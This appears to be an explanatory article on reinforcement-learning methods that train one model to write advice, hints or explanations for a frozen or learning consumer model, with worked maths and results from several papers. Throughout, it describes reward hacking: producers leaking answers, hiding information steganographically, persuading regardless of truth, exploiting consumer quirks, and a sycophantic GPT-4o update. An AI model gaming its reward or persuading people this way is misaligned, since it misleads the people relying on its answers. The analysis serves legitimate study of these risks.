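# Training one model to produce messages that move another model toward correct answers

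## What does it mean to train one model on another model's success?

Reinforcement learning can train one language model to write messages that help another answer questions correctly. The first model, the producer, writes a message about a question. The second, the consumer, reads the question and the message and gives an answer. If the answer is right, the producer receives a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the producer's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make similar messages more likely. The producer learns by trial and error, so it needs no examples of good messages to imitate.

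The message can take many forms. *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model to write keywords that steered ChatGPT's summaries of news articles towards reference summaries. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a model to write a single prompt that another model uses for every question in a task. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic that comments on an agent's work partway through a long job, such as a search for documents. Outsiders can query the strongest commercial models but cannot change their weights, so they can instead train a small model that writes to the large one. This is a common motive for such work, including the Advisor Models in *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

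### The objective

Write x for a question, m for the producer's message, y for the consumer's answer and R(x, y) for the reward, which is 1 if y matches the known right answer and 0 otherwise. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], where x ∼ D, m ∼ π(· | x), y ∼ C(· | x, m)

D is the pool of training questions, and x ∼ D means that x is drawn at random from it. The producer, π(· | x), assigns a probability to each message it might write after reading x. These probabilities depend on the producer's weights, θ. The consumer, C(· | x, m), assigns a probability to each answer it might give after reading the question x and the message m. The consumer's weights stay fixed throughout, so θ does not appear in C. E is the expected value, the average over many repeated draws of a question, a message and an answer. J(θ) is therefore the consumer's average accuracy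 when it reads this producer's messages.

Li and colleagues wrote nearly the same objective in 2023, but theirs scores similarity to a reference text instead of correctness. In Singhal and colleagues' version, m is a single prompt for a whole task. The producer writes it after seeing ten of the consumer's earlier answers, each marked right or wrong.

Let s(x, m) be the probability that the consumer answers x correctly after reading m. For a given question, the objective is then the sum of π(m | x) · s(x, m) over all possible messages. A message's truth, relevance and grammar affect J only to the extent that they change this consumer's chance of being right.

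Trainers can't observe s directly, so they estimate it by running the consumer. Polezhaev and colleagues let the agent finish the task once per critique. They also tried five runs per critique, which gave similar learning curves with smaller fluctuations but took more compute.

### How a score changes the producer

The producer's weights give every message a definite probability, and calculus gives the direction in which to nudge the weights to make any particular message more probable. A policy gradient method multiplies that direction by a number for how well the message did. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, boils the whole family of methods down to this product. A positive number makes the message more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. In symbols:

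∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(m | x) ]

Because C does not depend on θ, training does not require differentiating through the consumer. The trainer needs only the consumer's answers, so the method works on a model behind a commercial interface.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, no message gets a negative reward, so on an easy question the update raises the probability of nearly everything the producer wrote. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, typically an average reward. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the message makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. The reward minus the baseline, called the advantage, measures how much better a message did than the average.

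Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes that average from several attempts at the same question. The producer writes a group of messages for x, and the consumer answers after each one. Each message's score is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the consumer answers correctly after two of eight messages, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successful messages get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If only one message had succeeded, it would have got +2.65, so a success counts for more when it is rarer. GRPO does not need the additional network that older algorithms such as PPO use to predict rewards.

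If all eight messages succeed, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the producer learns nothing from the question. Polezhaev and colleagues discard such groups and sample new ones. Singhal and colleagues screened their questions beforehand and kept only those that the consumer answered correctly more often under good prompts than under bad ones. On some benchmarks this removed up to half of the training data.

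GRPO normally gives every word of a message the same advantage, so when a message containing a useful fact and a pointless flourish succeeds, training makes both more likely. Over many samples the credit for the flourish averages out, since it appears in failures about as often as in successes. But if the consumer happens to react to the flourish, the credit builds up just as it does for the fact. Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty in *AdviSD* for advice given over many turns, because the reward at the end does not specify which piece of advice should have been different, or how.

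Many trainers penalize the producer for moving too far from where it began. They keep a copy of the original producer, the reference model π₀, and subtract β · log[π(m | x) / π₀(m | x)] from each reward, where β sets the size of the penalty. The average of that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A message that the trained producer writes twenty times as often as the original did loses about 3β of reward. Li and colleagues used this form, while *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty directly into the training loss. The penalty has since become somewhat less common. Lambert notes that many projects training models to reason switch it off, and Singhal and colleagues set it to zero. A KL penalty discourages unusual wording but does not check content, so "The answer is C", which is ordinary English, may lose almost no reward.

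One can also optimise messages without training either model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-N selection, in which one draws N outputs from a model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Here that would mean sampling N messages from the producer, trying each on the consumer and keeping whichever helped most.

Selection can still pick strange messages. If one message in fifty contains a phrase to which the consumer overreacts, a sample of fifty has a 64% chance of including at least one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then reverses, selection beyond that point lowers it. *From Curiosity to Caution*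 (2026) reports this rise and fall in experiments as N grows. For messages, the imperfect score is one consumer's accuracy, and true quality is how well the messages serve their intended purpose.

### What the designer decides

The objective doesn't specify what the producer sees. A producer that sees the right answer can score well by copying it out, and one that sees only the question may well solve the problem itself and pass on the answer. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on tasks a model can solve in one pass, the critic may learn to solve the task and have the agent copy the solution, and that this can be the optimal policy under their reward. They therefore aim the method at tasks that require many steps and repeated interaction with an environment. A producer may also hold evidence that the consumer lacks, such as a document. It then has something useful to pass on, but it can also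 leave out whatever is inconvenient, a situation economists study as Bayesian persuasion.

Designers must also decide whether the consumer learns. If it is fixed, a message that works at one point in training will work just as well at the end. So will a phrase that exploits a quirk of the consumer, and the producer has the whole run to find one. A consumer that learns might come to ignore misleading messages. But the two models might also settle on a convention that outsiders don't share, since both get more reward when each can predict the other. Polezhaev and colleagues list several related methods from 2026. Some train both models together or in turns, and one uses a single shared model for both roles.

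The choice I expect to matter most to a casual reader is easy to miss because both versions look like "the consumer was convinced".

The producer receives a correctness reward when the consumer's answer matches the known right answer, and an approval reward when the consumer accepts what the producer argues for, whether or not it is right. A correctness reward requires an answer key, which many questions don't have. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States with asking which of two poems about a goldfish is better. For the poems, somebody's preference has to be used instead of a key.

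Suppose a producer argues for true claims half the time and false ones the other half. The consumer accepts 80% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, so the producer gets approval 70% of the time and the consumer reaches the right verdict 60% of the time. If the producer then adopts a more confident style and the consumer accepts 90% of both, approval rises to 90% but right verdicts fall to 50%. A reward for approval would therefore favour the new style, while a reward for right verdicts would penalise it.

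Something similar happens when the reader is a person. Lambert describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the chatbot warmly endorsed a user's claim to be both "god" and a "prophet", and notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to being supportive. Rewarding correctness removes the incentive to argue for falsehoods, but the producer can still get the full reward without giving good reasons if it always uses a confident tone to mark the right answer.

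### Three producers with the same score

The following example is invented. A flight leaves Lisbon at 14:40 and lasts 80 minutes. What is the local time in Madrid when it lands? The options are (A) 15:00, (B) 16:00, (C) 17:00 and (D) 18:00, and the right answer is C. Three producers each write a message for the same consumer:

- One producer writes that Madrid's clocks are an hour ahead of Lisbon's.
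- Another writes that the answer is C.
- The last writes "picture a calm harbour", which has nothing to do with the question, but this consumer happens to react to the phrase by choosing C.

With each message, the consumer picks C in 90% of repeated trials. The table also shows two tests that are not used in training. One gives the message to a different consumer. The other gives the original consumer the message and the four options without the question.

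| Message | Training consumer | Another consumer | Training consumer, question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a relevant fact | 90% | 85% | 30% |
| Names the option | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses an irrelevant phrase | 90% | 25% | 90% |

All three rows have the same expected training reward, 0.9, so if the three messages appeared in one GRPO group, the update would on average favour none of them. Which habit the producer learns would depend on what it tended to write at the start of training and, if there is a KL penalty, on how odd the wording is.

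Both extra tests are needed to separate the rows. Naming the option looks like the best message when the other consumer is the only test. When the question is removed, naming the option and the harbour phrase both score 90%, while the fact drops close to the 25% expected from guessing, because a fact about time zones is little help to a reader who does not know about the flight. Whether naming the option counts as a failure depends on the purpose. It is fine for someone who only wants the right answer from a producer that reliably knows it, but useless for someone who wants to learn the method or check the result.

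This kind of training has four main risks. Label leakage occurs when a message gives the answer away, openly or in disguise, instead of giving grounds for it. Steganography hides information in ordinary-looking text so that only some readers can use it. Persuasion moves the consumer towards an answer by means that would work equally well for a wrong one. A consumer quirk is a reaction peculiar to one consumer, which a message can exploit.

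## How is an advisor trained for a frozen model, and how much does it help?

An advisor is a model whose messages guide another model's work on a task. The model receiving the messages is frozen if its weights stay fixed.

The keyword hints for ChatGPT mentioned earlier come from a forerunner, Directional Stimulus Prompting. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained its advisors, models with under a billion parameters, in two stages. The advisor first learned to reproduce keywords that a program had extracted from a news article and that also appeared in the reference summary. Then, during reinforcement learning, it received the reward for similarity, plus a bonus for each keyword that appeared in the reference and a smaller penalty for each one that didn't.

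One article reported on a man who skied down a heap of dirty snow in Boston. After the imitation stage, the advisor's keywords included "65 inches" and "$30 an hour", and ChatGPT wrote about the snowfall and the volunteers the city had paid to clear it. The reference summary mentioned neither. After reinforcement learning, the keywords included "ski", "surreal" and "filthy", and the summary's word overlap with the reference rose from 47 to 71 out of 100. This was a showcase example. Across 500 test articles, hints raised the overlap scores by only a point or two.

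The gains were larger for dialogues about restaurants, hotels and trains. The hint in these dialogues was a short code for ChatGPT's next step, such as stating how many restaurants were available and asking about the type of food. With 80 training dialogues, ChatGPT's score on a combined measure of task success and wording rose from 68.4 to 82.8 after imitation and to 96.7 after reinforcement learning.

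### One training step

Advisor Models, the method of Asawa and colleagues, dispenses with both the examples and the fixed format. The advisor writes ordinary sentences and learns from reward alone. One of the tasks is to translate Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English. A training step goes like this:

1. The advisor, a small open-weight Qwen model, reads a Kalamang sentence together with translations of similar fragments. It writes eight different pieces of advice.
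2. GPT-4o mini, the consumer, translates the sentence eight times, each time with a different piece of advice in its prompt.
3. A program compares each translation with a reference translation and gives it a chrF score, which measures how many short strings of characters the two share.
4. GRPO uses the eight scores to update the advisor alone.

Training an advisor this way, with 20 passes through 200 sentences, takes 32,000 calls to the consumer. Asawa and colleagues estimate that that many calls to a frontier model would cost thousands of dollars, so they trained the advisors with cheap consumers and then tested them on expensive ones.

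In the Kalamang set-up, the advisor gives advice and the consumer then answers. For tax questions, the consumer makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the consumer revises. The advisor only has to check an attempt, which was found to be easier to learn, but the consumer has to run twice per question.

In software repair, which takes many turns, the consumer works on a bug in a code library, and after every five actions the advisor reads what has happened and writes again. The reward is zero if the bug is unresolved and between 0.5 and 1 if it is resolved, with faster fixes scoring higher. A fix in 10 steps gets 0.875, and a fix in 30 gets 0.625. Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the consumer decide when to ask for advice, but frontier models rarely asked.

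### Results with the training consumer

The trained advisor raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax questions from 64.8% to 76.8%. On Kalamang, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 33.1 to 45.8, compared with 51.6 for a human expert. On the software task, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average number of steps fell from 19.1 to 14.4, and it still resolved 61.2% of the bugs.

The test sets are small. The tax test had only 25 questions, so a gain of 12 points amounts to three questions, and all 25 came from the easiest level of the benchmark. The standard error of an accuracy near 70% on 25 questions can be as high as 9 points, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because both systems answered the same questions. The translation test had 50 sentences. The software test had 49 bugs, all from one Python library, so the advisor may have learned more about that library than about how to give programming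 advice.

Asawa and colleagues also compared their advisors with GEPA, a program that searches for one good prompt to use on every question. GEPA reached 58.4% on tax and 33.0 on Kalamang, no better than the consumer alone on either. An advisor has an advantage because it can write different advice for each question.

This advantage is clearest when the advisor learns facts that are unavailable to the consumer. In one experiment, five named users each wanted reviews of a certain length, which the prompt did not state. The advisor learned the lengths from reward alone and scored 0.94 out of 1. With 100 users it scored 0.85, whereas a prompt that listed every user's preferred length scored 0.63, about the same as no advice.

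Training the advisor did not significantly improve results on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Asawa and colleagues explain that GPT-4o mini already had whatever knowledge a 7-billion-parameter advisor could learn to supply about such problems. Training an advisor is also less effective than training the consumer directly when its weights are available. Direct training on Kalamang raised a small open model's score from 31.2 to 42.4, while training an even smaller advisor for it raised the score to 39.0, about 70% of the gain.

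### Untrained advice can lower accuracy

Before training, the advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax task from 64.8% to 52.0%, even though the three-step design is meant to guard against harmful advice by starting from the consumer's own attempt. On the software task, the untrained advisor reduced the average number of steps to 13.7, fewer than with the trained advisor, but the share of bugs resolved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. The untrained advisor made no difference on Kalamang.

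The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline. On tax, training added 24.8 points over the untrained advisor. More than half of that only made up for the harm the untrained advisor had done, so the gain over having no advisor was 12 points.

Agrawal and colleagues saw a smaller version of the same effect with newer models. An untrained advisor with 8 billion parameters lowered the average scores of both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both main benchmarks. A more capable advisor can also lower performance. When Gemini 3.7 Flash advised another copy of itself on simulated telecom customer service, the success rate fell from 91.5% to 83.6%.

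### Transfer to other models

Asawa and colleagues then gave the finished advisors to consumers that had played no part in training.

| Task and measure | Consumer | Alone | With advisor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini (training) | 64.8% | 76.8% | +12.0 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% | +18.4 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini (training) | 33.1 | 45.8 | +12.7 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 | +4.9 |
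| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | +1.6 |
| Software, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash (training) | 19.1 | 14.4 | −4.7 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 | −5.4 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 | −1.0 |

Every new consumer improved, and on the software task none of them resolved fewer bugs. The size of the improvement varies a lot. Asawa and colleagues write that an advisor naturally helps its training consumer most, which holds for Kalamang but not for tax, where GPT-5.2 gained half as much again as GPT-4.1 mini. On software, Gemini 3 Pro saved more steps than the training consumer but a smaller share of its total, 17% against 25%. (The paper's abstract credits Gemini 3 Pro with 24.6%, which is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

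Much of the variation seems to depend on what information the new consumer already has. With advice, GPT-4o mini translated Kalamang about as well as GPT-5 did without it, so most of the advice probably gave GPT-5 no new information. The tax result is harder to explain. A stronger model may make better use of good comments, or the difference may be noise, since there were only 25 questions.

Transfer is evidence against one of the risks from the previous section. If the advice had worked only through a quirk of GPT-4.1 mini, as "picture a calm harbour" did with one invented consumer, it should not have helped GPT-5.2. Models from the same company may share some quirks, so the transfers from GPT to Claude and from Gemini to GPT are stronger evidence.

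Transfer is much weaker evidence of whether the advice informs its reader, since a message that names the answer also helps other models that read it. Checking how often the tax advisor gets the sum right by itself would help show whether it simply passes on its own result.

The paper's samples of advice, taken from the software and review tasks, give mixed evidence. For a bug in a library's "statistics" property, the untrained advisor wrote a long plan with a guess at the fix. The trained advisor told the consumer to look at that property first and gave a one-line command to search all the files for "statistics". This is sound guidance that any programmer could follow, and it leaves the repair to the consumer.

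For a user who wanted ten-word reviews, the trained advisor asked for eight to ten words on *Frankenstein* and then wrote a review itself: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." The consumer would earn a reward of 0.91 if it copied this eleven-word review. There are no samples of the advice for tax or translation, the two tasks with right answers that an advisor could give away.

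### Learning when to advise

Since advice can do harm, an advisor should sometimes give none. Agrawal and colleagues built this option into AdviSD, published in September 2026. Before each of the consumer's responses, the advisor writes either advice or a marker that means "no advice". The consumer sees the advice only for that response.

AdviSD trains the advisor with GRPO on the final outcome, as Advisor Models does, and adds a more specific training signal. After an imperfect episode, a reviewing model reads the record and picks out up to five points where the advice was wrong, missing or unnecessary, with a note on each. A copy of the advisor is given the note and acts as teacher. Training then moves the advisor's next-word probabilities, computed without the note, towards the teacher's. This is called self-distillation because the teacher and student are the same model with different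 information.

Some of these corrections are useless for a particular consumer. Agrawal and colleagues describe a consumer that searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. A reviewer might suggest better advice for both stages. Only the booking advice would make a difference, but training the advisor on the search advice would still alter the weights it uses everywhere else.

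AdviSD therefore filters the corrections. For each point that the reviewer flagged, the advisor calculates how likely the consumer's actual response was with the advice in view and without it:

c = (1/T) · Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | with advice) − log π(yₜ | without advice) ]

Here y₁ to y_T are the words of the response, and π is the probability that the advisor itself assigns to each word given the words before it. If c is close to zero, the advisor would have predicted much the same response without the advice, so the advice probably made little difference and AdviSD drops the correction. It keeps corrections where c is large, whether positive or negative. To set the threshold, Agrawal and colleagues measured c for advice borrowed from unrelated tasks and chose the value that 95% of the measurements stayed below. In one run the threshold was 0.41, meaning that real advice had to raise or lower the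 typical probability of a word by a factor of about 1.5. When the advisor said nothing, c is zero by definition, so AdviSD skips this test and always keeps the correction.

The score is a proxy, because it measures the advisor's predictions and not the consumer's behaviour. A small mathematical model shows why filtering could still help. An advisor chooses between two pieces of advice. In half of all situations, the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 10%. In the other half, the choice makes no difference. Corrections from the first half favour the better advice by 80 to 20, and corrections from the second half are neutral. As the advisor improves, avoidable failures become rarer, so neutral corrections make up more of what it learns from and push it back towards choosing the two equally often. Learning from corrections alone, it ends up choosing the better advice 65% of the time.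 If it keeps neutral corrections at a quarter of the rate of the others, it reaches 73%. The argument assumes that corrections favour good advice less strongly when they come from situations where the choice makes no difference, which may not be true in practice.

The main test was BFCL-v3, a benchmark in which models use software tools over several turns, for example to book travel. It had 320 test tasks, and each trained method had three separate training runs, so these results are more reliable than those for Advisor Models.

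| Source of advice | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained 8B advisor | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| The consumer's own model | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| 8B advisor trained on outcomes only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| AdviSD with randomly chosen corrections | 62.9% | 60.6% |
| AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

AdviSD scored 6.4 points higher with Gemini and 4.2 points higher with Claude than the method in the fourth row, which follows the Advisor Models recipe. Most of that advantage disappears when AdviSD picks the same number of corrections at random, which suggests that the filter's choice of corrections matters.

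Teaching the advisor when to stay silent seems to have contributed less. In one run, it declined to advise 24% of the time early in training and 44% late. But every trained advisor in the comparison could abstain, and when Agrawal and colleagues removed the corrections to silence, AdviSD lost only 1.7 points with Gemini and 0.6 with Claude.

These advisors also transfer between models. When advisors trained for Gemini were used with Claude, and vice versa, without further training, they beat outcome-only advisors swapped the same way by 3.1 points in both directions, but did less well than advisors trained for the model they were advising. On four other tool-use benchmarks, AdviSD raised the average score from 74.5 to 77.2 with Gemini and from 70.4 to 74.0 with Claude.

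In one published exchange, a user asked for a flight within budget and said that any travel class would do. Without an advisor, Gemini asked which class the user preferred and booked nothing. An advisor at an early stage of training solved the task for Gemini by writing out the entire booking command, with the airports, date, card and "economy" filled in, and Gemini carried it out.

### Warnings and fixed menus

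Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, studied which advice changes what a consumer does. Their advisor reads the consumer's next action before it is taken and predicts what will follow. In a pilot study, 77% of the messages that changed the consumer's action warned of a failure or a dead end, compared with 29% of the messages that did not. Passing on only the warnings worked nearly as well as passing on everything.

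They therefore trained an advisor that warns only when it predicts a problem. They first trained it to imitate warnings that another model had written after comparing failed attempts with successful ones, then trained it with GRPO while it advised a frozen Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, rose from 54.6% to 71.4% after imitation and to 78.9% after GRPO. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites, it rose from 72.7% to 75.0% and then to 80.4%. The advisor also helped two other Claude models, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5.

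An advisor can give advice too rarely. Most steps in the raw training data needed no warning, and an advisor trained to imitate those data without adjustment gave advice on only 3% of steps in ScienceWorld and helped less. Much of the benefit on ScienceWorld seems to come from familiarity with the game, since showing Claude a successful run of the most similar past task, without an advisor, brought it to 70.2%.

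Reinforcement learning is not always necessary. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained an advisor purely by imitation for Samaya AI's financial research agent. A teacher model used the agent's graded attempts to select the advice that would have helped, and the advisor learned to make the same selection from the question alone. The agent's score on FrontierFinance, a benchmark of research questions by experts, rose from 52.9% to 56.6% in a single evaluation. Adding reinforcement learning brought no further improvement.

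The best level of detail depended on the model receiving the advice. The finance agent, which runs on a large model, gained most from general reminders, such as to cover every company named in the question. A 4-billion-parameter shopping agent did not improve when told to check all the option buttons, and it did worse when reminded to verify the product type. Telling it exactly which size button to click raised its score by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale.

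Because the teacher sees the right answers, it could easily include them in its advice. Koyluoglu prevents this by making the teacher choose from a fixed menu of 103 general instructions, none of which may contain a name, date or figure. The 2023 keyword hints also had a restricted format, but here the restriction serves as a safeguard. The drawback is that the teacher can't give useful advice that isn't on the menu.

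## When the producer is given the answer, does it teach or just tell?

Koyluoglu's finance teacher saw the right answers but couldn't pass them on, because it had to choose its advice from a fixed menu of instructions. Without such a restriction, a producer that sees the answer can repeat it. Explanations rarely score as well as bare answers, because the consumer may misread a step or make an arithmetic mistake. If a consumer is right after 98% of bare answers and 80% of explanations, for example, training will keep shifting the producer towards bare answers.

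### A right answer now, or success later

Telling may be fine when only the current answer matters, as with the booking command that AdviSD's advisor wrote out. But a pupil, or a model in training, will later face other problems without the producer, so its success while it can see the message is the wrong thing to measure.

Help that gets people to more correct answers can leave them learning less. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises, about 1,000 high-school students practised maths with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in the exam, which they sat without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a more extreme set-up, in which an assistant for fraction problems already had every solution and gave it to anyone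 who typed "answer?". On later problems without AI, the 191 people who had used the assistant performed worse and persisted less than the 163 who had not.

Language models already tend to help too much. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) found that models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of cases, compared with 5.4% for human helpers. They narrowed the problem until little of it was left in a further 45.1% of cases, compared with 29.7% for humans. Seeing this help did not improve student models' scores on new maths and coding problems. An audit in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) flagged at most 5% of teachers' messages as leaks, even when the teachers could see the solution, but it counted only messages that made the problem trivial.

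### Explanations that make sense without the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of Sakana AI gave a 7-billion-parameter model both a question and its worked solution and trained it to write the reasoning that connects them. They call such models Reinforcement-Learned Teachers (RLTs). The explanations are meant as training data for other models, the students, which are then tested without the teacher.

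Training a new student to judge each explanation would cost far too much, so a fixed student, also with 7 billion parameters, does the scoring. Write x for the question, a for the solution and m for the explanation. The reward is:

r = r₁ − λ · r₂

r₁ = avg log S(a | x, m) + α · min log S(a | x, m)

r₂ = avg KL[ T(m | x, a) ‖ S(m | x) ] + α · max KL[ T(m | x, a) ‖ S(m | x) ]

S and T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each successive word. The averages, minimum and maximum are taken over the words of the solution in r₁ and the words of the explanation in r₂.

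The first term, r₁, is high when the student, given the explanation, assigns high probability to the solution. The trainer feeds the student the question, the explanation and the solution, and records the probability it gave to each word of the solution. The student never writes an answer, so every explanation gets a graded score, even when the student would have failed the problem every time.

The second term, r₂, penalises steps that would look implausible to a reader who does not know the answer. At each word of the explanation, it compares the probabilities the teacher assigns when it can see the solution with those the student assigns given only the question and the explanation so far. Suppose the teacher is 90% likely to write "53" next. If the student gives "53" a probability of 1%, that word adds about 3.8 to the divergence, counting all other words as a single alternative. If earlier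 steps have already raised the student's probability to 60%, the word adds only about 0.2, so the penalty is much smaller when the explanation leads up to the number than when it states it without support.

Cetin and colleagues use this term alongside the usual KL penalty. The minimum and maximum keep one bad leap in reasoning from being masked by many easy words. With λ at 3 and α at 0.01, the parts of the reward were roughly equal in size at the start.

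The teacher trained for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 maths and coding problems. It then wrote explanations for the same problems, and new students learned from them. The main comparison is with students that learned from edited reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. The tests covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH 500) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

| What the 7B student learned from | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
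|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Edited DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| RLT, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| RLT, no minimum or maximum | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| RLT, no r₂ | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |

Students trained on the teacher's explanations averaged 49.5, a modest lead over the 46.6 for students trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the average by 1.1 points, and each student answered each question once. The lead was larger when students learned from just 1,000 examples (47.4 against 42.4) and smaller for 32-billion-parameter students trained on the full set (73.2 against 71.5). In all these comparisons, the teacher was about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1.

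The last row of the table shows the clearest case of telling. Without r₂, the teacher learned to copy out the solution and present it as an explanation. On a problem about how many sheets of paper are needed to print N pages double-sided, the teacher's "reasoning" was the reference solution word for word, including the headings. Copying scores very well on r₁ because language models readily repeat text already in their context. Students that learned from such explanations did worse than students with no further training.

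Removing only the minimum and maximum did less damage, but the explanations grew to nearly twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's. Many of their steps were repetitive, which spread the penalty for difficult steps over more words.

Cetin and colleagues also checked whether explanations with higher rewards teach better. Before reinforcement learning, they had the teacher write 16 explanations for every problem and ranked them by reward. They made one training set from all the top-ranked explanations, another from all the second-ranked ones, and so on, and trained a student on each. The correlation between a set's rank and its student's performance was just over 0.89. Training on the top set alone gave 90% of the improvement that came from training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This is good evidence that the reward is a useful way to rank ordinary explanations, but weaker evidence about the stranger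 ones that might emerge during reinforcement learning, since the teacher wrote these explanations before that training.

Skill at solving problems did not make a model a good teacher. Cetin and colleagues trained another copy of the 7B model with the ordinary reward for correct solutions, then used its reasoning to prepare a student for reinforcement learning. That student averaged 38.6 after reinforcement learning, below the 40.8 of a student that had no preparation. A student prepared the same way with an RLT's explanations averaged 50.5.

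What the teacher receives also matters. An RLT receives a full worked solution, which contains a method as well as a result. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested less helpful information in self-distillation, the technique AdviSD uses. When the teacher copy received only the final answer, average accuracy fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points. A worked solution to an unrelated problem did less harm. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this technique, reports a similar result for strong teachers and weaker students. On C-Eval, a benchmark of exam questions, students scored 59.5 when the teacher received the final answer and 63.0 when it received nothing extra.

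### Hints for a model that is still learning

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train the producer and the consumer together. Their method, HiLL, addresses the problem that GRPO learns nothing from a question the model always gets wrong. The consumer, which they call the reasoner, is learning to solve maths problems, and a second model, the hinter, helps with the ones it can't yet solve:

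1. The reasoner tries a question eight times. If every attempt fails, the hinter steps in.
2. The hinter reads the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints.
3. The reasoner tries eight more times with each hint.
4. GRPO updates the reasoner using its attempts with the best hint, and updates the hinter using the rewards of all four.

The reasoner takes its final tests without hints, so there is a risk that it learns to solve only problems that come with one. Xia and colleagues contrast "try factoring the left-hand side", a strategy the reasoner might have found itself, with a hint that gives the factors of x² − 5x + 6 and so does the important step for it.

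They measure the difference with hint reliance. Let τ be a complete attempt at question q, and let P_h(τ) and P(τ) be the probabilities that the reasoner writes it with and without hint h. The attempt's reliance is log P_h(τ) − log P(τ). It is zero if the hint did not change the attempt's probability, and large if the reasoner would almost never have written the attempt without the hint. The hint's reliance, ρ, is the average of this value over correct attempts made with the hint.

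A short derivation connects ρ to success without the hint. Let p_h and p be the reasoner's chances of success with and without it. The probability of any particular correct attempt is the chance of being correct times the chance of that attempt among the correct ones:

P_h(τ) = p_h · P_h(τ | correct) and P(τ) = p · P(τ | correct)

Taking logarithms, subtracting and averaging over correct attempts made with the hint gives:

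ρ = log(p_h / p) + KL[ P_h(· | correct) ‖ P(· | correct) ]

The first part is how much the hint raises the success rate. The second is how much it changes the kind of correct solution that the reasoner writes. A KL divergence is never negative, so ρ is at least log(p_h / p), and rearranging gives the bound:

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ)

Suppose the reasoner succeeds 50% of the time with a hint whose reliance is 2.3. Since exp(−2.3) is about 0.1, the bound guarantees a success rate of only about 5% without the hint. With a reliance of 0.5, it would guarantee about 30%.

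The bound describes the reasoner at one moment, before it has learned anything from the hinted attempts. It does not imply that practising on low-reliance attempts will raise p, though that is a reasonable guess. HiLL offers hints only after eight failures, so p is usually small, and any hint that works well must then have a large ρ. For example, if p is 0.01 and the hint raises success to 0.5, ρ is at least log 50, or about 3.9.

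The reward also uses a different quantity from the one in the bound. To avoid penalising long solutions, Xia and colleagues divide each attempt's reliance by its length, which gives ρ̂. For the share p̂ of the eight hinted attempts that succeed, a valid hint earns:

R = [1 − p̂⁸ − (1 − p̂)⁸] · exp(−max(ρ̂, 0) / 0.3)

A solution of 500 tokens with a reliance of 0.01 on each has ρ̂ = 0.01, so the second factor is 0.97, which is almost no penalty. Its total reliance is 5, so with p_h at 0.5 the bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.003.

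By itself, the first factor discourages hints that blatantly give away the answer. It is the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, which GRPO requires, and it is highest when half the attempts succeed. If a hint gives away so much that all eight succeed, the factor is zero. HiLL also gives a reward of −0.2 to any hint it detects revealing the answer or an important intermediate result.

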